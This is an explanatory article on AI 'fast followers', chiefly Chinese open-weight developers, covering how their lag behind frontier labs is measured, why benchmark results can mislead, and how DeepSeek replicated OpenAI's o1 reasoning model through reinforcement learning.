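# Fast followers in AI: how trailing developers learn from frontier releases

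## What is a fast follower in AI?

A fast follower in artificial intelligence (AI) is a developer that trails the strongest models and uses what the leading developers release to decide what to build, and to build it sooner than it otherwise could. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any released model has reached at a given date, and a leader is a developer with a model at the frontier. The lag is the time between a leader reaching some level of capability and a trailing developer reaching the same level. A follower builds partly on what leaders reveal, so a laboratory that worked in isolation and arrived two years after everyone else would have a lag but would not be a follower.

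The leaders in December 2026 are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Hong (2026) put Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

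Google's place among the leaders is less secure. On GDPx, a deliberately hard test of professional work run by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). However, Carbon beat Fable 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows, according to the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. A strict reading of the definition could count two leaders, with Google close behind.

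The best-known followers are the Chinese companies Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Most of their releases are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. Some followers are Western. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey of new open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) single out Beam, from the American company Reflection, and the Nemotron models, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. They add that Nvidia has long relied heavily on models from DeepSeek, itself a follower, to train Nemotron.

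A developer's rank can change within weeks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot announced the model in October, it ranked fourth on testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, above GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI then each released a new model. By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

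### How developers build a model, and what a release shows

Developers build a language model in stages, and a follower may be better placed at some stages than at others. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This gives it broad knowledge of language and the world, and post-training then makes it a useful assistant. One form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards it for success. The model practises in an RL environment, which is a set of tasks with tools and an automatic check of success. A simple environment might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug, a command line, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed.

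Outside observers think each training stage leaves its own mark on the finished model. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's latest models very capable but very unpleasant to work with, and guess that the cause is a lot of RL on top of poor SFT data. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

There is firmer evidence of how much post-training can improve a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, only three months after the original. In the results that Franzen collected, its score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. According to Brand and Lambert, the phone maker Xiaomi similarly kept the pre-trained base of its previous MiMo model and spent far more on RL. So a follower that already has a decent base can gain a lot, at least on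 tasks like these, without paying for pre-training again.

Outsiders mostly reach a leader's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. The customer pays by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it writes. Anyone with an account can question the model repeatedly and study its answers, within the company's limits. The model's behaviour is the largest source of information that a release makes public.

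Followers also learn from what a developer publishes at launch. Anthropic's product page compares Fable 5.2's scores with those of rivals on each test and refers readers to a system card, a long document on how the company tested the model and what it found about safety. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), adds that the model writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Price and speed are useful to customers, and they are also weak evidence of a model's size, because a bigger model generally costs more to run and runs more slowly.

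Leading developers withhold details of how they built their models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Fable 5 as undisclosed at its release. Followers with open-weight models tend to disclose more. The Kimi K3 release page (2026) gives the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and names the two new components of its architecture. A leader can therefore learn more about how a model was built from such a follower's release than the follower can learn from the leader's.

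### Why following can cost less than leading

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI developers use most of their computing power, or compute, for experiments rather than the final training run. Many experiments fail, and the leader pays for those as well as the successful ones. Its release then shows other developers what worked.

Suppose there are ten candidate methods, each costing $10 million to test, and only one works. A leader that tests them in random order will run five and a half tests on average, counting the successful one, and spend $55 million. If the leader's release revealed which method works, a follower would spend only $10 million. Releases rarely reveal that much, but if one lets the follower rule out just five methods, the follower can expect to run three tests and spend $30 million, a little over half of what the leader spent. The follower also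 knows that one of the ten methods works, which the leader could not be sure of when it started.

Knowing that something is possible may help followers a good deal. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success leads others to put effort into matching it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of the design but not the specific architecture or the training innovations, and within seven months it had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used around half the compute. This is roughly what one would expect of a fast follower working quickly from partial information.

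Followers also have less compute, which works against these savings. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Those are two fairly small companies, and the comparison doesn't cover Alibaba, which is much larger. National figures also show a large gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of ten to one and estimates that this equals one to two years of progress. If that is roughly right, a lag of four months is surprisingly short, and something other than compute must be helping the followers.

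Epoch AI lists three ways a developer with less compute might make up the difference: out-innovating the leaders, replicating their methods, or training on their models' outputs. For each, Epoch AI asks whether it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders. A trick that doubles the efficiency of both leaves a ten-fold gap in compute unchanged.

Of these, only out-innovating the leaders could by itself put a follower in front. Having few chips may even encourage innovation, since it gives a developer good reason to gamble on methods that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several admired ones. Epoch AI is still doubtful, because testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes compute, and richer companies pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, adjusted for purchasing power. The most important innovations, including the Transformer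 (the architecture behind today's language models) and reasoning models, also came from Google and OpenAI.

In replication, a follower learns a leader's methods through gossip, from researchers who change jobs, or by reconstructing them from public information. Epoch AI doubts this route partly because of the time it takes. Even a follower that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release would have to run its own training, for perhaps three months, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and one would expect the share spent on experiments to be small if copying removed the cost of finding out what works. On this evidence, my invented example of a follower that runs a single $10 million test is too optimistic.

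The last route is distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs. Epoch AI thinks it is the most promising of the three and guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Overall, Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it does not rule out that they could.

### Where the label comes from

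People debating AI first used the phrase "fast follow" for a country, China. In November 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a thread on Chinese AI strategy, which Larks (2024) reposted to an effective altruism forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. The label appears in Larks's title, but the reposted thread describes the strategy without using those words.

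Gwern was summarising Hsu, a commentator who had long talked up China's scientific strength. In Hsu's account, Chinese science avoids daring leaps but does world-class follow-up work once the target is clear, so Beijing saw no need to race. It could let the Americans pay to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, then catch up within a few years and sell the results more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did after Tesla. Gwern was mainly criticising the American side. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the version on his own website, he asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two, since its success would show every rival that it could be done and give them something to imitate.

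The claim that China is relaxed about trailing depends on Hsu's remarks and may be wrong, though the argument about imitation does not depend on them. A reply to Larks's post quotes the podcast Gwern drew on, in which Hsu describes "quiet confidence" that China will do the AI training it needs and will not fall far behind, with national plans for chips and data centres. Hsu later clarified that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier.

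Astral Codex Ten describes a later version, which it says some observers call "fast follow". In this plan, China spends a decade trying to catch up in chip production, accepts models one to two years behind in the meantime, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does. According to a footnote, this account comes mostly from personal conversations. Both versions describe a national plan, and neither shows that any particular company has adopted one.

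It is hard to say how much of the companies' position is strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach partly to government policy that favours putting AI to use and partly to necessity, since smaller budgets and American export controls on advanced chips make it nearly impossible to match American spending. Chinese policy also contributes to the chip shortage. After Washington relaxed its controls on one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers.

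Why a developer follows helps predict what it will do when it gets more chips. One that follows by choice will keep following, because following is cheap, whereas one that follows because it lacks chips will use them to try to lead. The companies' current products are consistent with either explanation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices for DeepSeek's model of $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. A company content to be second might charge that little, but so might one that cannot yet build anything better. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is one of the few Chinese executives who talk about AGI, which suggests that DeepSeek at least would rather lead. Nvidia is the clearest example of a company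 that follows by choice, since it designs the chips that everyone else is short of and still builds Nemotron with the help of DeepSeek's models.

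## How far behind are the followers?

Analysts measure a lag by counting the months from when a leader first reached the follower's score to the follower's release. If a follower releases a model in July that scores 60% on a test, and a leader first scored 60% in March, the lag is four months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap is the time a follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. It is a forecast, so most published figures give the backward-looking gap instead.

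Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the method, and a single analysis by scaling01 could be cited to support claims that China is weeks behind or nearly a year behind. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary ECI score, but 1.2 to 1.6 months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In a forward-looking estimate, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic offered that model to selected organisations.

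### How the ECI turns scores into months

A lag on a single benchmark is a poor guide, because a follower may be strong at web design and weak at mathematics. The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmarks. A model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

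score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability a model needs to score 50%, and s is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores at once, so a model need not have taken every test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

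On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% and one with a capability of 158 scores 83%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, the two models score 98% and 99.6%. They are still eight points apart in capability, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 33 percentage points to less than two. This is one reason followers can look level with the leaders on older benchmarks.

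Dividing a gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year gives the gap in years. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. An eight-point gap is therefore 8/14 of a year, or about seven months.

Epoch AI also measured an average gap of eight points for open-weight models in the first five months of 2026, but it put their average lag at four months. This is probably because leaders advance in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026. The frontier's trend line had passed 151 at the end of August 2025, which makes the lag almost eight months. But no leader released a model that good until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and counting from that date gives five months. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1, so the second method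 counts Kimi K2.6 as matching a model that was two points better. Both methods are valid, but comparing a lag from one with a lag from the other will show a change that did not happen.

### The lag on the ECI

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months and about seven points, slightly less than the gap in early 2026.

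Epoch AI's scores from the start of September 2026 allow the same calculation for individual models. Each lag below starts at the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower.

| Follower's model | Released | ECI | First leading model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.9 |
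| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated version | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 9.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | GPT-5 | 9.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.1 |

Headlines about the lag usually describe only the closest follower. MiniMax was more than twice as far behind as Moonshot, and the two American companies in the table, Thinking Machines and Nvidia, trailed most of the Chinese companies.

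These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. DeepSeek's updated model beat GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, by a tenth of a point. If it had scored very slightly lower, its lag would have been eight months instead of six. Epoch AI also gives a 90% confidence interval for each score, and Kimi K3's runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that range would mean a lag of about seven months, and one at the top about three, without counting any uncertainty in the leaders' scores.

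None of these models comes close to the newest leaders. Fable 5.2's score of 174, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matches, is about 17 points above Kimi K3's. At the trend of 14 points a year, gaining those points would take 14 months. But the leaders first passed Kimi K3's level only eight months before Fable 5.2 came out, because they improved much faster than the trend during the second half of 2026. It is also unfair to compare a follower's July model with a leader's November model.

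A fairer comparison would use Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, or the newer GLM-5.4, which Willison (2026) noted on his weblog, but neither seems to have an ECI score yet. According to Willison, Moonshot's own benchmarks show Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the ECI. If that comparison held on other benchmarks too, the lag in October would have been very short, but Kimi K3's record gives some reason to doubt it.

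### Does the lag halve in each era?

In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They think no single set of benchmarks should be followed over many years, because developers train their models to do well on a benchmark until scores approach the maximum, and then everyone loses interest in it. So they divided the history of language models into three eras and chose a set of benchmarks for each. They ran most of the tests themselves, set the best result in each era to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and averaged the results with equal weights. Then they counted the months until an open model matched the era's first closed model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private).

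The first era, early scaling, ran from 2022 to 2024. Its basket contained school mathematics problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. Meta released Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, in July 2023. It averaged 39.9. Meta closed the gap a year later with Llama 3.1, which averaged 86. That was almost 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

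The reasoning era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. The new basket of benchmarks included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. The followers started closer this time. DeepSeek's R1 was 12.1 points behind when it appeared in January 2025, compared with 35.8 points for Llama 2. An updated R1 closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

In the agentic era, customers began to use models as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For this era, Cloutier and colleagues chose four newer tests of software engineering, web research and knowledge work. They give two catch-up times because which closed model came first is debatable. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

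Three eras allow only two comparisons. The lag halved from 17 months to 8.5, and a further drop to 4.8 is fairly close to another halving, but a drop to six is less than a third. The second halving therefore depends on starting with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose it because experts found it more reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own basket of tests. If catching up is measured by test scores, GPT-5.2 seems at least as good a target.

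Followers in the reasoning era also seem to have caught up sooner largely because they started closer to the frontier. Meta took 12 months to get from Llama 2 to a model that closed a gap of 35.8 points, while DeepSeek took a little over four months to close a gap of 12.1. Both gained about three points a month. This comparison is only suggestive, because points from different baskets are not really the same size.

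The choice of benchmarks may matter most. Epoch AI's September scores on the ECI give a quite different history for the same starting models. Llama 2 was already level with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2023, less than five months after OpenAI put that model on sale. R1 passed o1-preview after a little over four months, and open models passed Opus 4.5 after four to five months. Kimi K3 was the first to pass GPT-5.2, after about seven months. The 2023 models' scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, which makes the Llama 2 figure uncertain too. Still, the index shows no sign that the lag has halved.

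Even so, open models have matched the first model of each new era, and since 2024 they have done so in well under a year. If that time halved again, it would be between two and a half and three months. Epoch AI allows three months for a training run alone, so followers could hardly match a model that quickly by waiting for its release and then copying it.

### The case of Kimi K3

Different measurements of one model can vary widely, as they do for Kimi K3. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Those three models were between one and seven weeks old.

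Kimi K3 also had excellent results in some outside tests. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's test of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further and claimed in the title of a report that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

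Moonshot's list, however, favored vision and agentic tasks, which scaling01 points out made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks. None tested very long inputs, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3's eventual ECI score was about five points below Fable 5's.

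The gap was larger in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

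Despite these results, the followers are improving in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which was itself an advance and had reached step 11 in the network attack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks, though UK AISI regards the evidence on long attacks as weaker. It also warns that the leaders' large gains of April 2026 were too recent for the estimate to show whether followers could repeat them. Later comparisons may be even harder because Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of its upgraded October model to carry out cyberattacks, as China Daily reported in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A poor score from that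 model could reflect these limits as well as Moonshot's lag.

*On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, so anyone who had extended that trend would not have been very surprised by the model. The essay describes Kimi K3 as a good model that does better on benchmarks than in practice, and argues that after correcting for this, it is about what one would expect from a model of its size.

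### Why measured lags mislead

A developer can raise its model's benchmark scores without making the model much more useful, usually by building RL environments whose tasks closely resemble those in a public benchmark and training the model in them. The model gets better at that kind of task, perhaps without ever seeing a question from the test, and its score then overstates its general ability. Leaders can do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more or gain more from it.

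The best evidence that something like this happens comes from CAISI's (2026) April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but on CAISI's nine benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so it matters that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, so there is no suggestion that DeepSeek invented its numbers.

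Two of CAISI's tests were non-public, and one of those covered software engineering, so it can be roughly compared with a public test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, Opus 4.6 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%. On CAISI's private test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 60% and 44%. Score differences shrink near the top of a scale, as the logistic formula implies, and converting scores to odds corrects for this. Opus 4.6's odds were about 1.3 times DeepSeek's on the public test and 1.9 times on the private one.

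This fits with training aimed at public benchmarks but doesn't prove it, since translating programs is a different skill from fixing bugs and DeepSeek may just be worse at it. The ECI points to a simpler problem, which is selective choice of benchmarks. Although the ECI relies heavily on public benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 149.2 on it in April, just below GPT-5's 150, which agrees with CAISI. A broad selection of tests was enough to remove most of the exaggeration, even without secret questions. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand complain that after every open release, each side cites the benchmarks that support its own estimate of the lag.

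Release dates introduce a separate error. A lag is measured from one release to another, but a leader may have finished its model long before the public could use it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, and estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5. If a leader waits 114 days, a follower releases at once, and the measured lag is 4.4 months, the follower is really about eight months behind. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, and GPT-4's was the longer of the two. That is a fair answer about the trend, because a constant delay cannot make a lag shrink, but it does not help establish how far behind the followers are now.

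An open-weight model may also take time to become usable after its announcement. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights on 27 July. Lambert thought the model's size might add a month before companies could adapt it and run it at scale, work that closed developers do before they announce a model. Brand was less worried because hosting companies now often get the weights in advance.

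The last difficulty is that test scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is in practice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own basket of agentic tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Brand, who used Kimi K3 for programming, placed it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would make it three to four months behind. Brand found its code simpler and more readable than that of OpenAI's models, but it missed unusual cases that they caught. This is one programmer's impression, though it agrees well with the ECI.

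On specialised work the gap can be much wider. Surge AI, which sells training data, tested models on tax work in *DAYJOB*. An attempt passed only if it met 95% of the marking scheme. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on 10.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 4.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed on 1.2%, GLM-5.3 on 0.4%, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max on none. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because a model that does most of the job well gets the same zero as one that does none of it. Some of the leaders' models were also newer than Kimi K3. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a lag of a few weeks.

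For easier work, a lag in capability may hardly matter. UK AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A customer with many such tasks would have little reason to care that DeepSeek reached that level five months later.

### Is the gap widening?

Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI quoted the remark in April 2026 and thought a widening gap was plausible for the next few years, because American companies were building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies could not match. Tang had no obvious reason to talk down Chinese models, including Z.AI's, although such a warning can help a company argue for more chips.

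The gap narrowed in the months after Tang's remark. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was about seven points below the frontier in January 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, between seven and eight points below in April, and only about five points below in July, after Kimi K3. The leaders gained more than 11 points between June and November, about twice their usual rate.

If the leaders keep up that pace, Tang could turn out to be right even with no change in the lag in months. A follower four months behind is less than five points below the frontier at 14 points a year, but would be more than nine points below at 28 points a year.

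## What did followers learn from the release of o1?

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is a good test of how much followers can learn from a release when the leader keeps its method secret. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. By late January 2025 two followers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had each published a model that did about as well on competition mathematics, along with a description of how they had trained it. It is still unclear whether they mainly learned something about the technique from o1 or mainly learned that the effort would succeed.

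### What OpenAI revealed and what it kept back

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the main technique behind o1, large-scale RL. The RL improved the model's reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. One graph showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute spent on RL, and another showed the same for the compute spent on answering. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

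o1's scores gave other developers a reason to try to match it. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74%. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th. But on some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview, the version available to customers, to GPT-4o. This difference was a clue to OpenAI's method, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem much more easily than it can judge an essay.

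OpenAI also published a few complete reasoning traces, in which o1 often broke off with a "wait" or a "hmm" and tried something else. Customers got only a summary of each trace. OpenAI said it hid the full traces after weighing several factors, including "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning. It did not disclose the training problems, the RL algorithm or the reward, so outsiders did not know whether OpenAI had scored each step of the reasoning or only the final answer.

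### Why a release helps when the method is secret

A release can save a follower money by ruling out research directions. If a follower has eight equally likely approaches, each costing one unit to test, narrowing them to two cuts the average cost of the search from 4.5 units to 1.5. That narrowing takes only two bits of information, because one bit is enough to halve the set of possibilities.

The example assumes that the follower already knew one of the eight would work, but nobody knows that before a breakthrough. Suppose the follower thinks there is only a 30% chance that any of them works. It will use 4.5 units on average if one does and all eight if none does, for an overall average of 6.95. Since it succeeds only 30% of the time, it needs about 23 units per success. A release that proved the goal was reachable, but gave no hint how, would cut that to 4.5, and the hint would then cut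 it to 1.5. With these numbers, the proof matters more than the hint because it reduces the units needed by a factor of about five, while the hint reduces them by a factor of three. If the follower had been 90% confident to begin with, it would have needed only 5.4 units per success, and the hint would matter more.

The proof also affects whether the follower tries. If success is worth ten units, a 30% chance of it is worth three, so a sensible manager would reject a search that takes almost seven. After the release, the same search takes 4.5 units and is sure to return ten.

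But hints can be wrong. If a hint leads a follower to try the wrong two approaches first, the follower will use two units on them and then an average of 3.5 on the remaining six. That is an average of 5.5 units, one more than with no hint.

### What outsiders guessed

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, thought outsiders had learned a lot. OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities", according to Hoogland's *o1 a technical primer* (2024). The announcement implied that o1 was an ordinary pre-trained language model with a new kind of post-training, so followers had no need to look for a new architecture. The open question was what OpenAI had done with its verifier, the program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. Hoogland described four possibilities, drawing on a talk by Rush and Ritter:

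- Generate many attempts, keep the ones that the verifier accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Hoogland called this "guess and check".
- Score each step of the reasoning with a process reward model, and train on those scores.
- Use the verifier to guide a search through the possible next steps, roughly as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo searched through moves in the game of Go.
- Join failed and successful attempts into a single text, so that the model learns from examples in which a mistake is followed by its correction.

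Hoogland doubted the last of these because Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had said that o1 developed such behaviour on its own. Rush thought process rewards were the most likely answer.

Nathan Lambert made a similar guess soon after the release, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. Partly because o1 was so expensive to use, he suspected that it wrote several candidates for each step and rated them as it went. OpenAI may have encouraged such guesses by reporting that o1's score on the AIME rose to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Lambert expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to build than a copy of ChatGPT had been, and listed good process reward models among the things it would need. In a chat thread on the day of the announcement, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), Rute had also compared o1 to theorem-proving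 systems that combine search with self-improvement by RL.

So informed outsiders got the broad category right within days, and then mostly bet on something more complicated than followers turned out to need.

### The replications

DeepSeek's method was close to the simplest on Hoogland's list. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model, and applied RL without first showing it any examples of human reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran tests if the answer was code, and rewarded the correct ones. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but none for individual steps.

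The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong answer about −0.6. GRPO adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move it.

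DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which required more than five million answers. The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces got longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek had not programmed it to. This fits Brown's remark about o1.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek used a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of SFT and RL to produce R1. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. So R1 had almost matched o1 in mathematics, but catching up took longer on the wider sets of tests described earlier.

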